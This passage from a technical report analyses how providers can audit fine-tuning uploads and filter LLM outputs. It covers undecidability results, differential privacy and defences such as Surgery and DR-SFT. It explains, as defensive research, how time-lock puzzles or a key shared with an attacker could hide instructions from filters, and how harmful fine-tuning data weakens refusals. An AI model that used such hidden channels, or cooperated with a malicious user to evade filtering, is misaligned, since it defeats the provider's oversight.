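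The theorem rules out only a checker that is always right. A checker can still block every harmful program by refusing everything it can't show to be harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless programs too, much as a simulatable auditor withholds some harmless answers. The museum could also ask an easier question, such as whether a program prints the code within its first million steps, which it can answer by running the program for that many steps.

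### From programs to language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to the filters that providers put on language models. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some of the texts that enter or leave a model are programs.
2. A provider permits or forbids a program according to what it does. For example, it may forbid malware.
3. The provider permits some behaviours and forbids others.
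4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can sort every program correctly into permitted and forbidden.
5. An algorithm can recognise which texts are programs, so a filter that judged every text correctly could also sort every program. No such filter exists.

The first premise is true, since models write a great deal of code. The second fits malware, but much of what providers forbid isn't a program. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a sentence that reveals Dina's salary, for example, because the harm comes from what a reader learns from it.

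Even for code, the undecidability results show only that any filter must misjudge infinitely many programs, and these could all be programs that nobody would ever write. The number must be infinite because a list of exceptions could correct finitely many mistakes, which would produce the perfect filter that the results rule out.

The argument also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real texts have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory, so the theorem "does not technically apply". They reply that working out what a program does is still difficult in practice, as in malware detection. That is a fair warning, but difficulty doesn't make detection impossible. Malware is hard to detect because its authors try to disguise it and thorough checks take a lot of computation, yet detectors that make mistakes are still useful.

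### The inference problem in databases

Bhavani Thuraisingham had already presented a similar result for databases at a workshop in June 1990. According to Sandhu's (1991) *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III*, Thuraisingham expressed the inference problem in terms of recursion theory, which studies what algorithms can compute, and showed that no algorithm can decide whether a database is insecure. Sandhu thought this "no surprise" and noted that there were many other ways to prove it. Thuraisingham's approach also related the problem to degrees of unsolvability, which rank undecidable problems by difficulty.

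The result concerns inference in general, so it depends on how much reasoning a user can do. Sandhu's short account doesn't list the rules of reasoning that Thuraisingham allowed. Stouppa and Studer give a version with explicit assumptions in *A Formal Model of Data Privacy*. They write everything the user knows, including the database's answers, as statements in first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "not", "and", "every" and "some". A secret leaks if it is true in every situation that fits those statements. To check for a leak, an auditor must therefore decide whether the secret follows from what the user knows, and no algorithm can do that for all first-order statements.

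With a simpler language, the problem becomes decidable. The theatre's auditor can tell exactly which salaries a set of totals reveals, because totals are only a small part of what logic can express. Stouppa and Studer give a polynomial-time method for ordinary databases whose queries use only "and" and "some", provided the rules that link records don't keep generating new records forever. For a richer language that describes categories and relationships, they show that an algorithm always finishes but may take exponential time.

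Ashby and colleagues give a different reason why the inference problem has no general solution: a database can't account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. This would be true even if every logical question were decidable.

Database researchers responded by turning to narrower problems. Thuraisingham recalls in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* that methods for particular kinds of inference followed the general result. T. Y. Lin had recommended this approach in remarks printed in Lunt's *Research Directions in Database Security, II* (1990). Lin pointed out that mathematicians infer theorems from axioms, so a defence against all inference would have to stop people from working out mathematics. Lin thought it more reasonable to identify and block the easy inferences.

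### When any text could be a coded message

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a result that also holds for texts of limited length, so they proved a second theorem. It is about a filter that sees only the model's output, and it makes three assumptions:

- The model can encode its output in any way the user describes, as long as the encoding is invertible, meaning that somebody who knows the method can recover the original exactly.
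- Encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it acceptable. If the user can decode the result, the filter must forbid that too.
- The user may know any decoding, and the filter can't tell which.

By the theorem, the filter must permit every text or none. To prove this, suppose the filter permits text *a* and forbids text *b*, and let *g* be the encoding that swaps *a* and *b* and leaves every other text unchanged.

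1. *g* is invertible, because swapping twice restores the original.
2. *g*(*b*) = *a*, so a user who knows *g* can turn *a* back into *b*.
3. The filter must therefore forbid *a* to anyone who knows *g*.
4. It can't tell who knows *g*, so it must forbid *a* to everybody.

This contradicts the assumption that the filter permits *a*. The proof works for any permitted text and any forbidden one, so a filter can't permit some texts and forbid others.

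The logic is sound, but the second assumption is too strict. Suppose two people each receive the sentence "The museum opens at ten" from a model, and each has a key that decodes it as "The vault code is 7391". The first person asked about opening hours and would have received the same sentence whatever the code was, so the reply revealed nothing about the vault. The second person's key assigns a different sentence to each of the 10,000 possible codes, and the model replied with the sentence for the real code. That person has learned the whole code, a leakage of 9.21 nats.

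In the second case, neither the output nor the key contains the secret. The sentence is about opening hours, and somebody who didn't know the code could have written the key. Together they reveal the code, but only because the model's choice of sentence depended on the code. A better rule would therefore depend on whether the output would have been different if the secret had been different.

A filter that checks only the output can't apply that rule, but a provider can also check the prompts, which will usually describe the encoding because the user has to explain it to the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover checks that use both inputs and outputs, though they argue that such checks would still face undecidability and decomposition attacks.

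The proof also assumes that no risk is acceptable. Almost everyone who receives the sentence about opening hours wants to visit the museum, so a filter that allows a small chance of error can let the sentence through.

### Limiting users to simple decodings

The theorem lets users know any decoding whatever, including one made for a single pair of texts. Suppose instead that there are only *M* decodings a user might know, and that the filter has a list of them. Each decoding pairs texts one to one, so the number of texts that it turns into forbidden ones equals the number of forbidden texts. If a share *s* of all possible texts is forbidden, the filter has to block at most a share

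*M* × *s*.

With a million decodings and one forbidden text in every 10³⁰, this is at most one text in 10²⁴. The filter no longer has to choose between everything and nothing. (Most possible texts are gibberish, so the share of useful texts that it blocks could be higher.)

The filter still has to try every decoding on each output. It could try a million, but a standard encryption method with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Short secrets are also hard to protect this way. If each of a million decodings extracted a four-digit number from a sentence roughly at random, about a hundred of them would produce 7391 from almost any sentence. A filter that blocked every match would block nearly everything, almost always because of a coincidence.

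### Testing every prompt

These theorems don't settle whether a provider can audit an upload, because an upload is not an arbitrary program. Training runs for a fixed number of steps and produces a model of fixed size. That model accepts prompts up to a maximum length and stops after a maximum number of tokens. The provider could in principle train it, try every possible prompt and examine every answer that the model has a real chance of producing. Whether the model ever reveals the vault code is therefore decidable.

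Glukhov and colleagues point out that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation. But this theoretical result requires unlimited memory, which no customer has.

Being decidable doesn't make the question practical to answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly ten tokens long is

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰.

A provider that tested a trillion ten-token prompts every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to test them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Ten tokens make only a short sentence, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens.

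Exhaustive testing is feasible only if the provider restricts what users can ask. Glukhov and colleagues describe a service limited to approved prompts and replies, which would work like a large lookup table. The theatre could give its staff a menu of 200 questions and check all 200 answers in a day or so. It could also judge the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues warn that checking combinations could become impractical for a larger service, and a fixed menu would remove much of a language model's usefulness.

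Most providers have to test a sample instead. If a million random prompts from ordinary traffic produce no harmful answers, the provider can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts would. This is good evidence about how the model treats ordinary users, but very little evidence about whether a customer trained it to misbehave on one particular prompt.

### Three different obstacles

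An auditor can fail because a problem is undecidable, because it takes too long to solve, or because the evidence is the same in harmless and harmful cases, and each of these failures calls for a different remedy.

| Obstacle | Would more computing help? | What else could help? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Not enough to settle every case | A narrower question | What an arbitrary program does |
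| Computationally hard | Yes, but the amount may be impractical | Approximate answers or extra refusals | Auditing counts of union members |
| Statistically indistinguishable | No | More information | Requests from accounts that nobody can link |

A problem can be hard even when a safe solution is easy to describe. If the theatre publishes the salary for each pay grade, hiding people's salaries is pointless unless it also hides their grades. Su (1991) proved in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* that blocking inferences of this kind while hiding as little information as possible is NP-complete. A database can avoid this difficulty by hiding more than it needs to.

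A per-example filter lacks information rather than computing power, and encryption shows why the difference matters. Ashby and colleagues repeat an example from Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern, who proposed measuring inference by how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another. By that measure, most encrypted messages reveal their contents completely because a reader could try every key, though in practice nobody has the time. Cryptographers call two kinds of text computationally indistinguishable if no feasible test can tell them apart, even if a test with unlimited time might.

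### Hiding an instruction from a filter

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove limits on filters, and these limits do apply to finite models. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts before they reach a powerful model the provider doesn't trust, and that must run much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless source.

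The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. In the best-known design, the solver starts with a number and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The maker can take a shortcut because they know two primes whose product is *n*.

For a toy version, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, start with 2, and set *t* = 10. The solver has to work through ten squarings:

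4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

The maker needs the remainder when 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is divided by *n* = 7 × 11 = 77. Because the maker knows the primes, they can divide the exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, in its place. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *t* is very large and *n* is too big for the solver to find its primes.

In the proof, the harmful prompt reads like an ordinary one, but its seemingly random word choices encode a puzzle containing an instruction that can be read only by solving it. The model in the proof can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these word choices from random ones.

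Ball and colleagues proved further results under different assumptions:

| What the filter reads | Time the filter has | Special feature of the model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model | Can solve the hidden puzzle | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
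| Prompts and outputs | Any polynomial amount, even more than the model | Hides puzzles in its own output | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though everyday computer security relies on one-way functions and public-key encryption. A large quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle, but cryptographers have since designed other puzzles that may resist quantum attacks.

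All four theorems show that certain models exist, but not that any model now in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a "contrived" way. The output theorem also needs a contrived definition of harm, under which an output is harmful because of the message locked in its wording. They argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it doesn't show how often filters will fail.

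Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter can guarantee safety without access to the model's internals. A fine-tuning provider usually has that access, along with the upload and the original model. It can also use far more computing time on one audit than the model uses on one prompt, so the main theorem's limit on the filter's speed needn't apply to an audit before release.

The result about a shared secret key may matter more for fine-tuning. Ball and colleagues accept that it is currently uncommon for a model to cooperate with a malicious user. But a customer who trains a model and later sends it prompts has an obvious opportunity to arrange a secret with it. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training could teach a model the necessary decoding, or that an audit of the upload would miss the attempt. If a customer succeeded, the provider could no longer rely on a prompt filter to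 detect the secret's use.

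## How much usefulness must be given up to limit leakage?

A provider that can't recognise every attack could instead limit how much any user, honest or not, gets from the system. Denning and her colleagues concluded in 1979 that a database can't offer both exact statistics for arbitrary groups and complete secrecy. Later researchers calculated how much accuracy a database has to give up to protect its data.

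### Noise and reconstruction

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies databases that hold one yes-or-no fact about each person and add random noise to every count. Suppose a chain of theatres records union membership for 1,000 employees, and every answer is within 5 of the true count. An attacker with unlimited time asks for the count in every possible group of employees, then searches for a membership list whose counts are all within 5 of the answers. The search must find one because the real list meets this condition.

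Any list that fits the noisy answers is nearly right. For the group of members it wrongly leaves out, the true count is the size of the group, while the attacker's list gives a count of zero. Both counts are within 5 of the same noisy answer, so the group has at most ten people. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly includes at most ten people, so it has at most 20 mistakes among 1,000 people. If the noise can be as large as *E*, the attacker makes at most 4*E* mistakes. Protecting most of the employees would therefore require noise proportional to the size of the database, which would make the counts worthless.

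Nobody can ask about every group that can be formed from 1,000 people, since there are about 10³⁰¹. But Dinur and Nissim showed that a feasible number of queries is enough to reconstruct almost everything if the noise is well below the square root of the number of people, about 32 here. An operator that wants less noise than this has to limit the number of queries.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, defined the guarantee that researchers now call differential privacy. Take two databases, *x* and *x*′, that differ in one person's record. For every series of answers that a user might see, the guarantee requires

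|ln[*P*(answers from *x*) / *P*(answers from *x*′)]| ≤ *ε*.

When *ε* is 0.01, changing Dina's record changes the probability of any series of answers by at most about 1 percent. A user can't learn much about her salary from answers that would have been almost as likely if she earned something else. This holds whatever the user already knows, so the operator no longer has to guess how many salaries Jun has found out elsewhere.

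The guarantee does not stop users from learning general facts. A database might show that smokers are more likely to develop heart disease, which could harm anyone known to smoke. Dwork and colleagues don't count this as a breach, since any one smoker's record made almost no difference to the finding.

To meet the guarantee, the operator first works out the sensitivity of a query, which is the most that one person's record could change the answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. For a salary total it is 50 (thousand euros) if nobody can earn less than nothing or more than 50. The operator then adds noise from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, called the Laplace distribution, with an average size of

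sensitivity / *ε*.

With *ε* = 0.5, each salary total is wrong by 100 on average. The two lighting totals that exposed Dina differ by only 22, so the noise hides her salary. But an error of 100 is about a third of the theatre's payroll total of 294, which makes that total useless. A company with 10,000 employees who earn 30 each would have a payroll of 300,000, and the same noise would change it by about 0.03 percent. Differential privacy can therefore distort totals much less in a large database than in a small one.

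The bounds of separate answers add up. If two answers have independent noise and the probability of each can change by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, the probability of the pair can change by a factor of at most *e*^(2*ε*). After *k* answers, the total is *kε*. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this total to a budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part more makes it more accurate but leaves less for the rest. If the theatre company wants a total of 1.0 over ten salary queries, each gets 0.1 and the average error rises from 100 to 500.

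An operator can get a somewhat tighter bound on the total privacy loss by accepting a tiny probability that the bound fails. The bound then grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries instead of the number itself. It still tends to overstate the loss, and Dwork points out in *Differential privacy* that loose bounds waste a lot of potential usefulness when a system combines many private computations.

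### Limiting what a model's answers reveal

Information censorship, the guarantee that Glukhov and his co-authors proposed for language models, applies a similar budget to a conversation. It uses the leakage measure from their experiments, but averages it over all the replies an attacker might get and adds up the leakage for all the forbidden answers:

expected leakage = sum over replies of *P*(reply) × {sum over forbidden answers of *p*(after) × ln[*p*(after) / *p*(before)]}.

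Suppose every possible vault code counts as a forbidden answer. A reply that reveals one digit leaves 1,000 possible codes, each ten times as likely as before, so the leakage is 1,000 × 0.001 × ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Revealing all four digits leaks 9.21 nats, exactly four times as much. The earlier score counted only the real code, so the digits' separate scores added up to far less than the total.

Glukhov and colleagues deliberately ignore what an attacker comes to believe about permitted answers. A reply that convinces the attacker of something harmless and false is no concern for the provider, even though it would score as very revealing on an ordinary measure of information.

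A censorship mechanism is anything that changes or withholds the model's replies. It meets the guarantee if expected leakage over *k* interactions stays below a limit for every attacker in a chosen collection, whatever *k* questions they ask. There are far too many sets of *k* questions to check, so Glukhov and colleagues proved a bound that starts from a limit of *ε* on each interaction alone:

total expected leakage ≤ *kε* + dependence.

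The dependence term measures how much each reply has in common with the earlier ones once the secret is fixed. It is zero for the vault digits, because the code alone determines every digit. But suppose the theatre's chatbot tells Jun that the next head of lighting cycles to work if and only if the new accountant does. Jun knows that two of the four candidates cycle but knows nothing about the accountant, so this reply alone leaks nothing about who the next head will be. A reply that the accountant cycles would also leak nothing by itself. Together the replies cut the four candidates to two, a leakage of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, all of which comes from the dependence term. Limiting the leakage from each reply therefore limits the leakage from the whole conversation only if the provider can show that this term is small.

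### Answering at random

The preprint and the published paper both include a simple mechanism that meets the guarantee. It returns the model's real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. The setting is

*t* = *ε* / (worst-case leakage of one real reply),

or 1 if that is smaller. The proof takes one step. An empty message leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is *t* times that of the real reply, which is at most *ε*. The decision to withhold a reply depends on chance alone, so, unlike many of the refusals in database auditing, it reveals nothing either.

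Suppose the most revealing reply about the next head of lighting would leak 1.15 nats, and the theatre allows a total of 1.0 over ten independent interactions. Each interaction may then leak 0.1, so

*t* = 0.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.09.

The chatbot answers about one question in eleven. Glukhov and colleagues show that if empty messages are worth nothing to the staff, the chatbot's usefulness falls by the same factor, to 9 percent of what it was.

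| Interactions allowed | Leakage allowed in each | Chance of a real reply | Real replies in total, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 43% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.87 |

A user gets less than one real reply on average, however long the conversation, even though the budget isn't strict. Jun began with a one-in-four chance of guessing the new head, and a leakage of 1.0 nats corresponds to raising his belief in the right person to about 83 percent. To keep his belief at 50 percent or below, the theatre would need a budget of about 0.35 nats, and the chatbot would answer only 3 percent of the time.

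Even then, the guarantee covers only the average leakage. With *t* = 0.09, Jun can ask the most revealing question ten times, which gives him a 60 percent chance of getting the real reply at least once and learning everything it contains. The expected leakage is still only 0.60 × 1.15 ≈ 0.69 nats, well within the budget. If the secret does its damage as soon as one person learns it, the theatre should care more about that 60 percent chance than about the average.

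### Users who want to learn something

Another mechanism might do less damage than random silence, so Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to all of them. It assumes that honest users want knowledge, and it measures a reply's usefulness by how much information it gives them about their own question. For any mechanism that limits the leakage of one interaction to *ε*,

user's expected gain ≤ *ε* + *H* + *P*.

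*H* is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the forbidden question. *P* is how much the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question. The bound uses the forbidden question and attacker that make *H* + *P* smallest.

Suppose a lighting technician wants to know whether the next head of department currently works full-time. Anyone who knew the name would also know the answer, so *H* is zero. The technician can learn little more than *ε* unless the reply points towards a permitted answer, which here means someone who didn't get the job. If a visitor asks what is on tonight, the question is unrelated to the appointment, so *H* is large and the theorem hardly limits what the visitor can learn.

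The loss of usefulness therefore falls on people whose honest questions overlap with forbidden ones. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of how to win an elderly person's trust, which a new carer and a fraudster might both want to know. The theorem gives only an upper bound on usefulness, though, and a badly designed mechanism can fall far below it. If the theatre applied the random mechanism to every prompt, the visitor would get an empty message 91 percent of the time even though the listings reveal nothing about the lighting department.

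### Three doubtful assumptions

The limit covers only attackers whose starting beliefs are in the chosen collection. Differential privacy doesn't have this restriction because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker believes. A language model provider could make the collection very broad, but that would raise the worst-case leakage. Someone who starts with 10,000 possible vault codes can gain 9.21 nats from one reply, eight times as much as in Jun's case. With the same allowance of 0.1, the chance of a real reply falls to about 1 percent.

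The 9 percent figure also depends on a worst case that most questions don't come near. The guarantee has to cover the most revealing question anyone could ask, so the mechanism treats every question as if it were that revealing. In the 2024 experiment, though, the more successful of the two attacking models extracted an average of 0.95 nats over about six exchanges in biology. A total limit of 1.0 nats on that average would have required no censorship.

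If the provider could estimate how much answering each question would leak, it could answer the harmless ones every time and toss the coin only for the rest. But that requires a reliable way to judge leakage, which the provider lacks. Answering some kinds of question more readily than others could also leak information if the difference depended on the secret.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats refusals as worthless. The chatbot could reply that the theatre will announce the appointment on Friday, or direct the technician to the personnel office. If such a reply were worth half as much as a real answer, the usefulness in the ten-question example would be 54 percent instead of 9. A good refusal could therefore preserve more usefulness than a small improvement in *t*. However, it would have to leak nothing, and the provider would have to write it without knowing which question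 the attacker is pursuing.

### A privacy bound on training examples

A provider could apply the same idea to fine-tuning by adding random noise during training. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the noise is large enough that replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome, such as the trained model giving a particular answer, by a factor of at most *e*^0.01, or about 1 percent. Replacing *m* examples can then change that probability by a factor of at most *e*^(0.01*m*).

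| Examples in the group | Bound for the group | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | × 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.2 | × 1.22 |
| 100 | 1 | × 2.7 |
| 500 | 5 | × 148 |
| 5,000 | 50 | × 5,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

If an attacker slips 20 bad examples into an otherwise honest upload, the bound is useful, and a 1 percent chance of a harmful answer can rise to at most 1.22 percent. But a fine-tuning customer controls the whole upload. For 5,000 examples the bound is 50, which gives no practical protection, because even an answer with a probability of one in a billion billion could become almost certain. According to lecture notes from OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project, such a guarantee usefully protects groups of up to about 1/*ε*, which is 100 examples here.

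The provider could instead set a tight bound on the whole upload. With a total of 0.1, the 5,000 examples together can make any answer at most 1.105 times as likely as it would have been after training on any other upload of that size. This would protect the vault code, but the hospital that wanted discharge letters in its house style would get almost nothing for its money. If the model would use that style 2 percent of the time after training on somebody else's data, it would use it at most 2.2 percent of the time after training on the hospital's.

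Dwork and colleagues make the same point about databases. If the bound for one record is far smaller than 1/*n* in a database of *n* records, any two databases give nearly the same answers, and no statistic is useful. A bound of about 1/*n*, however, lets a large database release good statistics while hiding individuals. That compromise works because the users want the general pattern and the secret is in a single record. In an upload, the harm can be in the general pattern, as when the theatre's 200 hiring decisions taught a model to reject everybody over fifty. Noise that hides individual examples would leave that pattern intact.

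Information censorship fits better in one respect, because it limits only what the provider has forbidden, so a limit on the vault code needn't affect discharge letters. But the ceiling on what honest users can learn still applies. If the museum's own security firm wanted to train an assistant that knows the code, the limit would remove the knowledge the firm was paying for. The random mechanism also has an equivalent in fine-tuning, a service that trains 9 percent of the jobs it receives and returns the untouched model for the rest, though its customers would presumably keep resubmitting.

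### Training that restricts harmful change

Several research groups try to suppress only the harmful part of what an upload teaches. They give up the mathematical guarantee but keep most of the useful learning.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, start from attention heads, the components with which a model decides how much each token should draw on every other token. Many heads put most of their weight on one token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head, *Surgery* measures how strong the sink is when the model reads harmful answers and when it reads refusals, and subtracts the second figure from the first. The more harmful data a model had trained on, the more heads had a positive difference. *Surgery* therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

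new loss = loss on the upload + *λ* × (average over heads of the difference, counting negative ones as zero).

The provider computes the differences on its own harmful answers and refusals, so it doesn't have to identify the bad examples in the upload.

The main test trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics, of which zero to 20 percent were harmful. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 8.42 percent of test requests after training with *Surgery*, compared with 23.10 percent after ordinary training. Its mathematics score was 68.70 with *Surgery* and 65.58 without. Even when every example was harmless, the penalty cut harmful answers from 15.1 to 5.5 percent, so it also helps honest customers whose data would have accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Training took 0.24 hours with the penalty and 0.19 without.

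Other results in the paper do show a loss of usefulness. On Gemma 2, *Surgery* had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 8.2 percent, and scored 77.1 in mathematics, while a rival method had a rate of 12.8 percent and scored 82.5. A customer might well prefer the rival. When the researchers cut the size of the training steps to a tenth, *Surgery* reduced harmful answers to 1.5 percent, but its mathematics score fell to 19.4, compared with 47.7 for ordinary training with the same small steps, so the model may have learned little harm because it learned little overall. The harmful examples in the uploads were openly harmful and came from the same collection as the ones the defence used for its penalty. On two other sets of harmful requests, the rates of harmful answers were still low, at 9.5 and 13 percent.

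An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, tested a harder case, in which a single training example contains both useful and harmful material. Their method, DR-SFT, compares two reference models. One has normal safety training, and the researchers deliberately trained the other on harmful data. For each token in a training answer, the method looks at the probability that each reference gives it. With the small setting the researchers chose for another parameter, the strength of the training on that token is roughly

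2 × *p*(safe) / [*p*(safe) + *p*(harmful)], or 1 if that is smaller.

A token is trained at full strength if both reference models give it the same probability. If the safe model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the harmful model gives it 0.09, the strength is 2 × 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.2, so the customer's model learns that token a fifth as strongly.

The table shows the scores on the customer's task and the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after training on one set of mixed examples.

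| Model and task | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, DR-SFT | Harmful, ordinary training | Harmful, DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 40.6 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2, summaries | 51.5 | 49.1 | 77.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 76.1 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5, summaries | 51.1 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3, mathematics | 63.4 | 64.5 | 91.5 | 42.0 |
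| Gemma 3, summaries | 50.5 | 47.9 | 90.0 | 75.4 |

DR-SFT always helped, and it usually lowered the task score by one to three points. But only the result in the first row would satisfy a provider. On Gemma 3 with summaries, three in four harmful requests still succeeded. The method did far better when the harmful examples stood alone, with harmful requests succeeding 2 to 4 percent of the time on one set and 9 to 17 percent on another. After training on ordinary dialogue summaries with no harmful examples added, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 20–25 percent to 2–14 percent, but honest customers would lose 1.2 to 3.2 points on the summarising task.

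An and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends entirely on the harmful reference model. If that model's training didn't cover some kind of harm, the two reference models don't differ on it, and the method learns the harmful tokens at full strength.

DR-SFT has a further weakness when harm is spread across examples. A token's strength depends only on the example that contains it and on the two fixed references, so DR-SFT works like a per-example filter that weakens tokens by degrees instead of keeping or removing whole examples. If neither reference has been trained on information about the museum, both will give each digit of its vault code the same probability, and the model will learn all four. *Surgery*'s penalty isn't tied to single examples, so it might restrain harm that builds up across an upload, but only if the harm looks like answering requests that the model used to refuse.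 Both papers tested ordinary harmless uploads, but neither tested an attack whose harm comes only from combining individually harmless examples.

Other defences look at the dataset as a whole or repair the model after training. *SLDR* (2026), a defence against malicious fine-tuning, describes several. BDS gives each example a safety weight that depends on the full upload and a set of safe examples, so the proof about per-example filters doesn't apply to it. After training, Antidote removes model weights that appear to produce harmful answers. Panacea adds a correction to the trained model, chosen to make harmful answers as unlikely as possible.

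It is hard to rank these methods from their published scores because the same method can score very differently in different papers. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports an average harmful score of 5.68, compared with *Surgery*'s 8.42, and accuracy close to that of ordinary training. But with 5 percent harmful examples, ordinary training scored 67.9 in one *Safety Anchor* experiment and 21.0 in *Surgery*'s main test, although both used 8-billion-weight Llama models. Lisa, an older defence tested in both papers, scored 52.45 in the first and 13.88 in the second. To compare the methods, a provider would have to run them on its own model and its own customers' tasks.

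### Comparing the costs

A provider that wants less harm from fine-tuning can reject suspicious uploads, restrict the training, accept only customers it has vetted, or close the service. We can compare these options using the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, ten of them harmful, counting the loss of one honest customer's fully useful model as one unit. We assume that restricted training reduces each model's value by 3 percent, which is within the range of losses that An and colleagues measured on ordinary summaries. We also assume that vetting turns away 5 percent of honest customers, though this figure is only a guess.

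| Measure | Honest customers affected | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting flagged uploads | About 100 | The whole model | 100 |
| Restricting all training | 9,990 | 3% | 300 |
| Vetting customers | About 500 | The whole model | 500 |
| Closing the service | 9,990 | The whole model | 9,990 |

Test scores don't directly measure value to a customer. A three-point loss might not matter to a theatre that summarises its emails but might make a medical product unusable. Still, the table shows why a small loss for every customer can add up to more than a severe loss for a few. Restricted training gives up as much usefulness as rejection if it makes each model 1 percent less useful.

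Rejecting uploads is harder on the affected customers than restricting training, and those customers may not be a random selection. The auditing agent tested through OpenAI's service gave high risk scores to some harmless uploads in Kashmiri and in biology. If such errors are typical, the same kinds of customers would repeatedly have harmless uploads rejected. Restricted training spreads the loss of usefulness evenly across customers and doesn't require accusing anyone.

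Vetting can discourage attackers who don't want to identify themselves, and it makes repeated attempts under new accounts harder. It doesn't prevent accidental harm. A hospital with a clean record can upload ordinary letters that weaken a model's refusals, and Anthropic's business training made its own model less honest. Vetting also burdens newcomers, small firms and people with good reasons for privacy, whatever they intend to upload.

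Closing the fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, stops every attack that depends on it. Rejecting flagged uploads would catch about six of the ten attacks. Closure would stop about four more, but it would also deny honest customers another 9,890 models. It is therefore worthwhile only if each of those four attacks would do as much harm as about 2,500 customers' models do good. Help with a biological weapon could easily be that harmful, but a chatbot that swears would be far less so. Attackers can also move to another provider or fine-tune an open model on their own computers, so closure prevents only the harm that requires the better model.

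A provider can also combine measures by training flagged uploads with restrictions rather than rejecting them. Its hundred or so falsely flagged customers would then each lose about 3 percent of a model's value, so the total loss would be the equivalent of about three models instead of a hundred. But some attackers would get a partly harmful model instead of nothing. The number of such attackers depends on how well the restrictions work on the provider's own model, and DR-SFT's results ranged from almost complete protection to hardly any.
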